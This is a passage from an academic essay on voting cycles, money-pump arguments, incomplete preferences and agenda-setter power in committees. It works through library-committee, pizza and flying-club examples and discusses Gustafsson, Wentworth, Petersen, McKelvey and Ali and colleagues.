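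These cases can't give us a rate, because researchers report the cycles they find and not the many votes in which they found none. Eerik Lagerspetz's study of Finland, which used to choose its president through an electoral college, comes closer. He examined ten of these elections and found two cycles, possibly three. He too had to infer what the electors preferred, and ten elections is a very small sample. But the share is far higher than in any of the surveys of voters. An electoral college is also more like a legislature than an electorate is, because its members belong to parties and bargain with each other.

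### From electorates to committees

How well the findings on elections apply to a committee depends on what it is deciding. A board choosing a chief executive from a shortlist of three is much like an electorate, because the list is fixed, the candidates differ in ability, and the directors probably agree to some extent about who is good. Cycles should be uncommon there, though one unusual ranking matters far more among nine directors than among thousands of voters.

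Dividing money is different. Three departments can share £100,000 in 5,151 ways, even if each share has to be a whole number of thousands. No department's share counts as the moderate one, and whatever the current division, some majority can gain by taking money from whoever is left out. Theory gave most reason to expect cycles in this situation, where there are few voters and many options, but the surveys of elections provide almost no evidence about it.

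Cycles also go unnoticed in committees. Suppose a committee votes on five proposals two at a time, dropping the loser after each vote. It votes on only four of the ten possible pairs, and those four votes can't form a cycle because a proposal that has lost is never voted on again. The minutes will look consistent even if the members' preferences cycle. The library committee's cycle was discovered only because the committee was willing to reopen its decision every month.

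None of these counts covers corporate boards, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one that does. Even complete minutes would not be enough to detect cycles, because they usually record what a board decided but not how each director ranked the alternatives. Experimenters avoid this problem in laboratory committees by assigning preferences to the members. A researcher studying a real board would have to ask the directors to rank every option before the meeting, and the directors would have to answer honestly.

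## Can a committee be money-pumped?

A money pump is a series of trades that a decision-maker accepts one by one and that leaves it where it started, but with less money. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the earliest example, from 1955. A dean has three contracts that differ in rank and salary, and a new professor prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. The professor pays the dean $20 for each swap, and after three swaps has the original contract and $60 less.

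A trader can do the same to the library committee. The committee plans to build a reading room (A). The trader offers to arrange a switch to digitising the archive (B) or repairing the roof (C), charging £100 from the bequest for each switch. Assume every member would give up several hundred pounds of the bequest to get a project one place higher in their own ranking.

| Offer | In favour | Against | What the committee then has |
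|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | Members 2 and 3 | Member 1 | The roof, £100 poorer |
| Swap C for B | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 | The archive, £200 poorer |
| Swap B for A | Members 1 and 3 | Member 2 | The reading room, £300 poorer |

The committee is back to the reading room but has £300 less to build it, and the trader can offer the same trades again. All three members are worse off than when they started, although each voted for two of the three trades.

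Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would still prefer X at some small price, which is plausible for one person. But with three members, each majority here is two to one, so the fee has to be small enough for both members of the majority. If member 3 only slightly prefers the reading room to the archive, £100 is too much, and the last trade fails.

### Members who look ahead

So far the members have voted sincerely, meaning for the option they prefer in each vote without regard to later votes. If they instead know all three offers and one another's rankings, and the trader leaves as soon as they refuse an offer, they can reason backwards from the last offer.

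If the committee ever held the archive, members 1 and 3 would pay to go back to the reading room. Members 2 and 3 prefer the roof to the reading room, so they vote against swapping the roof for the archive, even though the archive is member 2's favourite. The opening vote is therefore a choice between the reading room and the roof, and members 2 and 3 choose the roof. The committee stops there, having paid £100 for a trade that a majority thinks is worth the money. Member 1 has lost out, but the trader hasn't pumped the committee.

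Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money pump with foresight* (2000) showed that this reasoning, which many philosophers took to be a complete defence, fails against a persistent trader, who repeats any offer the committee refuses. Suppose there are three rounds. In the last round, the committee accepts whatever the trader offers, because a majority always prefers it to what the committee has.

Suppose the committee accepts the roof in the first round. In the second round, taking the archive leads back to the reading room, while refusing it leads to the archive one round later. Members 1 and 3 prefer the reading room, so the committee takes the archive and then the reading room. If the committee instead refuses the roof in the first round, taking the roof in the second leads to the archive, while refusing it again leads to the roof. Members 1 and 2 prefer the archive, so the committee ends up with the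 archive. In the first round, the members can therefore foresee that accepting leads to the reading room minus the fees and that refusing leads to the archive. Members 1 and 3 vote to accept, and the committee makes all three trades even though its members foresee the outcome.

This reasoning assumes that members would go on trusting one another to vote sensibly even after a vote that only a mistake could have produced. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the assumption with a different list of offers, in which accepting any offer ends the dealing:

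1. Pay £100 and keep the reading room.
2. Swap the reading room for the archive.
3. Swap the reading room for the roof.

If the committee reached the third offer, members 2 and 3 would choose the roof. So at the second offer the choice is between the archive and the roof, and members 1 and 2 would choose the archive. At the first offer, the choice is then between paying £100 for the reading room and getting the archive, and members 1 and 3 vote to pay. All three members would rather have the reading room for free, and they could have had it by refusing every offer.

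The committee loses more money if the list of offers is longer. Suppose the trader goes round the three projects a thousand times, making 3,000 offers, each £1 more expensive than the one after it. Reasoning as before, the committee accepts the first offer and pays £3,000 for the reading room it already had.

It would be odd for one person to pay a trader to go away, but the committee's vote to do so makes sense because members 1 and 3 are paying to prevent a later vote that they expect to lose. They might similarly pay a builder extra to sign the reading-room contract before anyone can propose the archive.

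### Whose mistake is it?

Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational. He assumes that the chooser knows every offer in advance, has fixed preferences, and should consider only the options still open. He also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Whether there are traders who would exploit circular preferences matters a great deal to a treasurer worried about the bequest, but not to Gustafsson, who thinks that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting one.

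Rabinowicz accepts that foresight doesn't protect the chooser but denies that being open to exploitation proves the chooser irrational. His doubt has more force when the chooser is a committee. Gustafsson discusses a defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares a money pump to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither is irrational. Gustafsson replies that the two players want different things, whereas a person's earlier and later selves in a money pump have the same preferences and should be able to coordinate.

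That reply doesn't work against a committee, because the majorities that win its votes are made up of different people who want different things. Every member can vote intelligently for what they want, and all of them can still lose money. Members therefore have a reason to object to a cycle besides Arrow's worry about the order of votes, since the committee can spend their money and get nothing for it.

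Gustafsson's assumption of fixed preferences may also fail for a committee, because its membership can change between votes. Suppose two of three members prefer the roof to the reading room, and the committee pays to switch to the roof. One of the two then retires, the successor prefers the reading room, and the committee pays to switch back. It has lost two fees, but its preferences were never cyclic at any point. Minutes that show a committee paying to return to its original choice are therefore weak evidence of a cycle, unless the same people held the same views throughout.

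### Resolving to refuse

The obvious remedy is for the committee to resolve in advance to refuse every offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen used the term "resolute" for a chooser who makes a plan and sticks to it, and Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can pump such a chooser. All three members would vote for the resolution if the alternative were paying £100 to keep the reading room.

But member 2 could move an amendment to take the roof instead, and member 3 would support it. A different majority would then prefer a plan to take the archive, and a third majority would prefer a plan to keep the reading room. The committee's preferences among plans cycle just as its preferences among projects do. It can still escape the cycle by choosing from the whole list at once. Yair Levy points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) that preferences between pairs of options needn't determine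 a choice from all three, since someone could choose at random. The members could draw lots for a project and agree to accept the result.

They then have to keep to the agreement. Gustafsson objects that following a plan against your own preference at the moment of choice is irrational, since your reasons for making the plan may no longer apply. If members 2 and 3 can get the roof by repealing last month's resolution, they have a reason to do so. A committee can solve this more easily than a person, by adopting a bylaw that a bare majority cannot repeal. Gustafsson would count this as an extra option with its own price. If a solicitor charges £500 to draft the bylaw, it is cheaper to pay the trader £100.

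### Committees that need everyone's consent

Suppose the library committee can now change its plan only if all three members agree. Each of the trader's swaps would give at least one member a plan they rank lower, so that member vetoes it, and the committee keeps the reading room and its money.

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2019) describes a committee of this kind that orders pizza. One member prefers pepperoni to no pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza. The other feels the same way about mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

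Nobody can money-pump this committee, because it accepts a trade only if neither member objects. No series of such trades can leave either member worse off than at the start, whereas a money pump would leave both worse off.

The committee's preferences are incomplete, like those of the board that needed four votes to choose between Leeds and York. If the pepperoni pizza became £1 cheaper, the mushroom lover would still refuse to switch. No utility function fits these preferences, because mushroom would need the same utility as pepperoni at both prices, yet both members prefer the cheaper pepperoni pizza to the same pizza at full price.

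Wentworth argues that any preferences over a finite list of options, even if they are incomplete, match those of some committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Two members are enough for the pizza example, but more complicated preferences may need more.

Gustafsson thinks that incomplete preferences are exploitable too. In his example the chooser has pepperoni and hears four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

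1. Pay £1 and keep the pepperoni.
2. Pay £2 and keep the pepperoni.
3. Swap it for mushroom.
4. Swap it for mushroom and pay £1.

The chooser has no preference between the toppings, so it might choose either at the last offer and end up paying £1 for mushroom. It is therefore safer to take the mushroom for nothing at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between paying £2 for pepperoni and getting mushroom for nothing, and again the chooser might choose either. Since it could end up paying £2 for pepperoni, it is safer to pay £1 at the start, even though refusing all four offers would have cost nothing.

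Gustafsson's example depends on the chooser being free to take either option when it has no preference. The pizza committee doesn't have this freedom, because its rule keeps things as they are whenever the members disagree. Both members can predict that the pepperoni lover will veto any swap to mushroom, so they refuse all four offers and keep their £1. They could lose money if a chair settled disagreements by tossing a coin instead, because one toss might swap pepperoni for mushroom and another might swap it back for a fee.

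Requiring unanimity creates a different problem, because the committee can miss a gain that every member wants. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, and its two members know that they can swap it for pepperoni and then swap the pepperoni for mushroom with £10 off the bill. Both would rather have mushroom with the discount than mushroom without it. But once they have pepperoni, the pepperoni lover will veto the second swap. The mushroom lover foresees this and vetoes the first, so they keep the mushroom pizza and pay full price.

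### Would a capable group complete its preferences?

The argument from coherence to goals relies on a theorem about choosers whose preferences are already complete. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone who violates completeness will lose money. A money-pump argument would have to establish that. This matters a great deal because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

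A chooser with incomplete preferences can also protect itself by never accepting anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. This rule never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that it looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it turned down A and now faces B and C, and the rule excludes B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and a chooser that looked ahead would have taken A.

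Gustafsson admits that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to follow their plans whenever they have no preference against doing so. He denies that it does, because an option that is no longer available shouldn't affect the choice. He may be right about what rationality requires, but we can still predict that capable systems will follow such a rule, because it is available to them, has no downside and prevents losses.

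Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw Wentworth's earlier claim that there is nothing wrong with incomplete preferences. Their new example gives two members these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom pizza to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up his veto. The pair then ranks all five pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

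Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and can switch only to anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can switch only to pepperoni. With both vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, for an average value of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. With the contract, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

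The right contract depends on which offers John and David expect. If the chance to trade anchovy for pepperoni came three times as often as the other trade, giving up his veto completely would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising whether he gives it up. If a draw made when they sign removes David's veto with a probability of one third, the two still eat anchovy three-quarters of the time and get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

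Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group like this has a reason to become a single utility maximiser. They present the argument as a sketch and admit that it could fail if the members can't agree on terms or expect different offers.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen disputes the conclusion. His immediate concern is the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down. Petersen proves that a chooser can keep its preferences incomplete and still avoid sure losses and never pass up sure gains. The chooser compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another, picks freely from the rest, and later avoids continuing in a way that some other acceptable plan had already beaten. Petersen also proves that following this rule never fills in the missing preferences if no new options appear,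 and can fill in only a limited number if they do.

A commenter on Petersen's article objected that under the rule the chooser still completes its preferences, only it does so at the start, when it picks its plan. Petersen replied that picking a plan isn't the same as preferring it. He gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

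I think Petersen is right that a single chooser needn't complete its preferences to avoid waste, but his result is less useful to a committee. When his rule requires a chooser to accept mushroom with £10 off, the chooser has no preference for keeping the pepperoni. The committee has no such preference either, but the pepperoni lover does and can veto the switch. The plan works only if something stops that member from using the veto, so the committee needs an enforceable agreement whether it completes its preferences or commits to one plan. Committing to one plan requires less of the members, because they don't have to settle every other comparison.

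Such agreements are difficult for real committees. The members have to foresee which proposals will come up and agree on how to divide the gains, and several contracts may benefit everyone but favour different people. One member usually has to give way first and trust the other's promise about a future vote. Secret ballots make it hard to tell who broke a promise, and a newly elected member may not feel bound by it.

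Wentworth and Lorell see a business opportunity here, since an outsider who arranged the contract could take a share of the gains. That makes most sense for a body such as a partnership, whose members stay for years and face similar choices repeatedly. A panel that meets once and could save £10 will keep its incomplete preferences, because hiring a lawyer to fix the problem would cost its members more than £10.

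## How control of the agenda decides the outcome

A chair who decides what a committee votes on can use cycles in the committee's preferences to get the decision she wants, just as the trader in a money pump uses them to collect a fee.

Suppose three members have £100 to divide, and each wants as much as she can get. Member 1 is the agenda setter, so she decides which proposals the committee votes on and in what order. Everyone votes sincerely. A proposal that passes becomes the default, the division that stands if the next proposal fails.

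| Vote | Default | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (34, 33, 33) | (50, 50, 0) | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 |
| 2 | (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | Members 1 and 3 | Member 2 |
| 3 | (60, 0, 40) | (99, 1, 0) | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 |

Member 1 has turned £34 into £99, winning every vote two to one. Members 2 and 3 both prefer the original division, and they would have rejected the final one if Member 1 had proposed it at the start. But each proposal leaves one member with nothing, and that member will then vote for a proposal that gives her only a little. Member 2 gained £17 from the first proposal she supported and £1 from the last.

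This works only if nobody else can make proposals. If member 3 could move to restore the original division, member 2 would support her and member 1 would be back at £34.

### When a plan is safe from every proposal

Every division of £100 loses to some other division, so a setter can always propose one that beats the current division. With other policies, there can be a plan that no other plan beats. This is true of a plan that meets Plott's symmetry condition, which requires that the plan be at one member's ideal and that the other members' ideals pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. When an odd number of members have different ideals, and each prefers whichever plan is closer to her own, any plan that fails the condition loses to some other plan.

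Suppose five councillors are deciding how much to spend on a roof and an archive. Their preferred amounts, in thousands of pounds with the roof first, are (40, 40), (20, 20), (70, 70), (20, 60) and (50, 30). No other plan can beat (40, 40) in a majority vote. The councillor who prefers (40, 40) opposes any change. The councillors at (20, 20) and (70, 70) want to move away from it in opposite directions, so no change can please both, and the same is true of the councillors at (20, 60) and (50, 30). At most two of the five will therefore vote for any other plan.

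If the last councillor decides that the archive needs £35,000 instead of £30,000, the plan (41, 41.5) beats (40, 40) by three votes to two. It is slightly closer to her new ideal, and also closer to (20, 60) and (70, 70). Every other plan can be beaten too, because none of the five ideals now has the other four in opposite pairs around it.

Larger electorates face a similar requirement. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, treat voters as spread smoothly over the possible opinions. A policy is safe from defeat only if, for every range of directions, as many voters want to move it that way as want to move it the opposite way. A perfectly round distribution of opinion allows such a policy, but one that bulges on one side generally does not.

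Single-peakedness and related conditions can't be relied on to make majority rule consistent when policies have several dimensions. Kramer (1973) showed in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule* that even very modest differences in taste then violate these conditions. He judged that for most purposes they were probably about as restrictive as requiring everyone to agree.

### What a setter can reach

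In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that if every plan can lose a majority vote to some other plan, an agenda setter can lead the group from any plan to any other through a chain of proposals, each of which a majority prefers to the one before. His theorem assumes two or more policy dimensions and members who vote sincerely and prefer whichever plan is closer to their ideal. In 1978 Norman Schofield extended the idea to preferences that don't depend on distance, as long as they change smoothly from one policy to the next. Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, needed only that members have continuous utility functions and that no two of them have the same preferences over any small region of policies.

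Under those conditions, McKelvey added, an agenda setter can generally lead the group even to a plan that every member likes less than another available one. For example, the library committee's three members have ideals of (20, 20), (60, 20) and (20, 60). Suppose their plan is (30, 30), and a clerk who is friendly with the builders decides what they vote on. The table gives each plan's distance from each member's ideal, so smaller is better.

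| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 30) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| (45, 45) | 35.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | Members 2 and 3 |
| (45, 0) | 32.0 | 25.0 | 65.0 | Members 1 and 2 |
| (0, 0) | 28.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | Members 1 and 3 |
| (70, 70) | 70.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 | Members 2 and 3 |

After four votes the committee is spending £140,000 instead of £60,000, and all three members would rather have the plan they began with.

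These results, often called the chaos theorems, establish only that a path exists. Somebody has to find it, put the proposals in the right order and keep everyone else from making proposals. If any member could move to return from (70, 70) to (30, 30), the motion would pass unanimously. Some have nonetheless read the theorems as a forecast that majority decisions will shift widely, and Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some authors even took them to rule out a science of politics.

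Moving away from the centre of opinion is also harder than moving towards it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, measure this with a circle called the yolk. A median line has at least half of the ideal points on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. For three members it is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their ideals, which for the library committee has a diameter of about 23 (in thousands of pounds). A winning proposal can be at most one diameter farther from the yolk's centre than the plan it replaces. The plan (30, 30) is about 2 from the centre and (70, 70) is about 54, so the clerk needs at least three successive votes to get from the first to the second, whereas the members can return in one.

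If the ideals satisfy Plott's condition, the circle shrinks to a single point, and no winning proposal can move the policy away from it. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably produce outcomes in the central area. Surveys of voters rarely find cycles, which fits this conclusion better than the idea that policy wanders endlessly, although those voters were choosing from fixed lists.

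### Members who see the next vote coming

Whoever controls the agenda can easily lead sincere voters. In the division of the £100, member 3 accepted £40 in the second vote and lost it in the third. A strategic voter would have foreseen that loss before the second vote.

How much this protects a group depends on which options cover others. Option A covers option B if A beats B and everything that beats A also beats B. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that if voters look ahead and the setter has to fix her list of proposals before the voting starts, she can't get them to adopt any option that the initial default covers.

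*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this limit with four policies. The default is Z, the policy the agenda setter likes least. She makes the proposals but has no vote.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

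Majorities prefer Y to Z, X to Y and W to X. If the voters are sincere, the setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and gets W, her favourite. Yet all three voters prefer Z, the original policy, to W.

If the voters look ahead and the setter's list is fixed, she can't get W, because Z covers it. Z beats W, and the only policy that beats Z is Y, which also beats W. But Z doesn't cover X, since Y beats Z and loses to X. The setter can get X by listing it first and Y second. In the second vote, Y will beat Z if the voters have rejected X, but will lose to X if they have accepted it. So the first vote is in effect a choice between X and Y, and voters 1 and 2 choose X, even though voters 1 and 3 prefer Z to X.

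The limit also depends on the kind of agenda. Shepsle and Weingast's theorem covers amendment agendas, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the American Political Science Review, points out that real agendas, notably in Congress, often take other forms. It argues that a setter has more influence when the analysis includes these forms, even if voters are strategic.

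One such form ends the debate as soon as a proposal passes. The setter can then list W, X and Y, in that order. If the voters reached Y, they would accept it over Z. A vote on X would therefore be a choice between X and Y, and they would accept X. That makes the first vote a choice between W and X, so they accept W.

### A setter who can respond to each vote

A chair can usually wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next, rather than announcing all her proposals in advance. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit herself to a proposal that she won't want to make when the time comes, so she loses the threat that made the fixed list work.

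Ali and colleagues asked which effect is stronger. In their model, the group votes in a known number of rounds, and in each round the setter may propose any policy against the current default. The policy that survives the last round takes effect. Everyone considers the later rounds when proposing or voting.

In the last round, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. She proposes Y if the default is Z, X if it is Y, and W if it is X. If two rounds remain and the default is Z, rejecting Y now would lead to Y in the last round, while accepting it would lead to X. A majority prefers X to Y, so it accepts Y now. Working backwards in this way gives the final policy for every default.

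| Default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

With three rounds, the setter proposes Y, then X, then W, as she would with sincere voters. Voters 1 and 3 support her each time because they prefer W to X, and passing each proposal leads to W while rejecting it leads to X. Voter 1 therefore votes three times to move away from Z, her favourite policy, knowing that the result will be W.

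All three voters would be better off if they agreed to reject everything and keep Z. But with one round left, voters 2 and 3 would gain by breaking the agreement and accepting Y. The library committee had the same difficulty when it tried to commit in advance to refusing a trader's offers. Ali and colleagues leave open how much an organised voting bloc could weaken the setter.

Their theorem generalises this example. They call a problem manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. If the number of options is finite and nobody ranks two of them equally, a setter with enough rounds can get her favourite policy from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough. When policies vary continuously, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes,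 under a mild assumption about how voters break ties.

When a problem isn't manipulable, the setter can get stuck. In a version of the example where majorities prefer X to both W and Z, voters who look ahead will move from Z to X but won't accept anything she likes better, however many rounds there are. If a majority also prefers W to Y, she would do better with a fixed list of W followed by Y, since voters would accept W to avoid ending up with Y. This works even though X would beat W, because voters never get to vote on X. Without the fixed list, voters know she would propose X if they rejected W, so they have no need to accept W to avoid Y.

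In a manipulable problem, the group ends up with the same policy whatever default it starts from. Its final choices then satisfy much of what Arrow wanted from path independence, but they do so because they follow the agenda setter's preferences. Unlike the dictator in Arrow's theorem, the setter may have no vote, and her power comes from the particular ways the voters disagree.

### How often problems are manipulable

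An agenda setter has far less power when the options vary along a single dimension. In the earlier example, the five councillors' favourite library budgets are £20,000, £30,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £90,000. Suppose each councillor prefers budgets closer to her favourite, and a chief librarian who wants £90,000 makes all the proposals but has no vote. If the default is £50,000, the median councillor's favourite, no increase will pass.

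The worse the default is for the median councillor, the larger the budget the librarian can get. If the budget falls to £20,000 when the council rejects her proposal, the median councillor, who prefers £50,000, will accept anything up to just under £80,000, because that is still closer to £50,000 than £20,000 is. The two councillors who want more will also vote for it. Extra rounds don't help the librarian here, since any further increase would lose the median councillor's vote. If the default is £40,000, she can get only just under £60,000. A school board that asks voters to approve its budget can have the same advantage if rejection would leave the schools with very little money.

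With two dimensions, the problem still isn't manipulable if the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals. With three or more, it is almost always manipulable, at least when everyone judges policies by straight-line distance. Ali and colleagues prove this for almost every arrangement of ideals. Their proof requires that no four ideals lie in a single plane and, when there are more than three dimensions, that this holds for any three dimensions considered alone.

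The proof relies on the fact that a small sideways step barely changes the policy's distance from the setter's ideal. If the current policy is 50 units from her ideal, moving it one unit at right angles to that direction leaves it 50.01 units away. In three dimensions, the possible sideways steps form a plane. A majority will want at least one of them unless the voters' preferred directions within the plane balance as in Plott's condition, which they almost never do. So the setter finds a small sideways step that a majority wants, then tilts it towards her ideal, just enough to make her better off without losing the majority. In two dimensions, the sideways steps all lie along one line, and the current policy can easily be at the voters' median on that line, where no majority wants to move it either way.

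Even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different, she can still get them to adopt her ideal policy, given enough rounds. But under a fixed agenda, the outcome stays near the default when the voters' ideals are close together, according to a theorem McKelvey published in 1986. A setter facing a one- or two-dimensional decision therefore has a reason to bundle it with another subject, even one on which the current policy is already her ideal.

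Money makes manipulation easier still. Suppose a chair who cannot vote can take a share of the £100, and the default is again £34, £33 and £33 for the three members. With one vote left, she can offer member 1 nothing and the others £34 each, keeping £32. With two votes left she can get £64, and with three she can get £97, leaving £2 for member 1 and £1 for member 3. Members 1 and 3 support her because rejecting her proposal would lead to the £64 division, in which they would get £1 and nothing respectively.

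Ali and colleagues show that in problems like this, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. A committee of nine that required eight votes could take more than three rounds, but nine would still be enough. The argument fails if one member has a veto, because the setter can't take that member's share without her consent.

The same logic predicts overspending. If a legislature can divide the costs and benefits of public projects however it likes, the agenda setter passes every project that has any benefit, including those that cost more than they are worth, and makes the voters bear all the costs.

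She also needs a deadline. Suppose the four-policy debate can continue until she stops making proposals or the voters reject one, and that the default is Y. The voters prefer X to Y, but they know that if they accepted X, she would propose W, which would beat X. Since they prefer Y to W, they reject X. If the next vote were certain to be the last, she could get X, because she could not then propose W. If the open-ended debate starts from Z instead, she can get no further than Y.

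Too many opportunities to propose can therefore weaken the setter. Ali and colleagues suggest that she might create a deadline by declaring a crisis or by tying her policy to something with a due date, such as raising the national debt limit. A budget already has a deadline, since a legislature can't keep negotiating this year's spending after the year has ended.

### What happened at the flying club

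Plott and a colleague, Michael Levine, belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and what kinds. Discussion had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about those. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own views about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

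*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that, within some range of circumstances, a group's decision can apparently be controlled through the agenda alone, but that the limits of that range and the exact principles behind the influence were still unknown.

An agenda for such a choice usually has to be a series of questions, because there are too many possible fleets, several hundred, to vote on two at a time. This gives power to whoever sets the agenda, even when there is no cycle. Suppose a smaller club of five members is choosing between trainers only, touring planes only and a mixed fleet. Two members rank trainers first, mixed second and touring last. Two rank touring first, mixed second and trainers last. The fifth ranks mixed first, trainers second and touring last. The mixed fleet beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner.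 But if the chair first asks whether all the planes should be of one type, the four members whose favourite is a single-type fleet say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet. The club then chooses trainers by three votes to two. If the chair had first asked whether to buy only trainers, three members would have said no, and the club would then have chosen the mixed fleet over touring planes by three votes to two.

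The rarity of cycles therefore offers only limited protection against agenda control when committee members answer each question sincerely. If the members who want touring planes looked ahead, they would see that the opening question leads to trainers and would vote to keep the mixed fleet available.

Researchers can measure the agenda's influence by running laboratory committees under different agendas, a comparison that a single club meeting doesn't allow. Levine and Plott's early experiments found a strong influence, but they severely restricted what members could say to one another, and several theories predicted that the influence would shrink once people could talk. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) tested this prediction in a setting designed to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose. The effect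 may be weaker in a board or a parliament, whose members have had more time to learn their chair's habits.

Evidence from real legislatures is less direct. Ali and colleagues cite work by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy. They also cite Alexander Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority, which suggests that donors value this authority. But disproportionate influence is much less than the complete control the model predicts, and a chair has advantages besides the agenda, including staff, expertise and allies.

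## Vetoes, supermajorities and committee systems as sources of stability

Legislatures mostly leave last year's laws alone, which is surprising if a majority can overturn almost any policy. In *Why so much stability*, Tullock (1981) asked for an explanation. The rules may stop majorities from acting on their preferences, by giving some members a veto, requiring a supermajority or splitting a decision into parts. Or members' preferences may keep the group near the centre of opinion, whatever its rules.

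### Consistency through vetoes

Only a dictatorship guarantees a transitive group ranking under the other conditions of Arrow's theorem. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed avoiding this result by dropping the requirement that ties be transitive. A fixed set of members then holds power, each with a veto. Gibbard (2014) calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy" in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper that dates from 1969. The name refers to the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block a law.

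To see why there must be such a set, take two decisive coalitions, each of which wins any vote on which its members agree, and suppose the members rank three options like this:

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both coalitions | A, B, C |
| In the first only | C, A, B |
| In the second only | B, C, A |
| In neither | C, B, A |

Everyone in the first coalition prefers A to B and everyone in the second prefers B to C, so the group has both preferences. By transitivity, the group also prefers A to C, although only the people who belong to both coalitions do. Their preference has therefore prevailed on one pair against everyone else's, and by the reasoning in Arrow's proof this overlap is decisive on every pair. It cannot be empty, because the group would then prefer A to C against the wishes of every member. Repeatedly taking overlaps leads to a smallest decisive coalition that lies inside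 all the others. Each of its members has a veto, because no coalition that leaves one of them out is decisive.

If this oligarchy has one member, that member is a dictator, and if it includes everyone, the group acts only when all its members agree. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls all such rules vastly unsatisfactory.

In the 1970s the economist Donald Brown required even less, only that the group's strict preferences contain no cycles. He found that if there are at least as many options as members, some members must belong to every winning coalition. Nobody can change the default without the consent of these veto players, but they may need other members' votes to change it themselves. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members, so each of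 the five can block a resolution but together they can't pass one.

A board of nine with no veto player can produce a voting cycle. Each member is absent from some winning coalition, so any eight members can win together, assuming extra support never hurts a proposal. If the directors rank nine options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, as in Condorcet's example, then each option beats the next by eight votes to one, and the last beats the first by the same margin.

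### How large a majority rules out cycles

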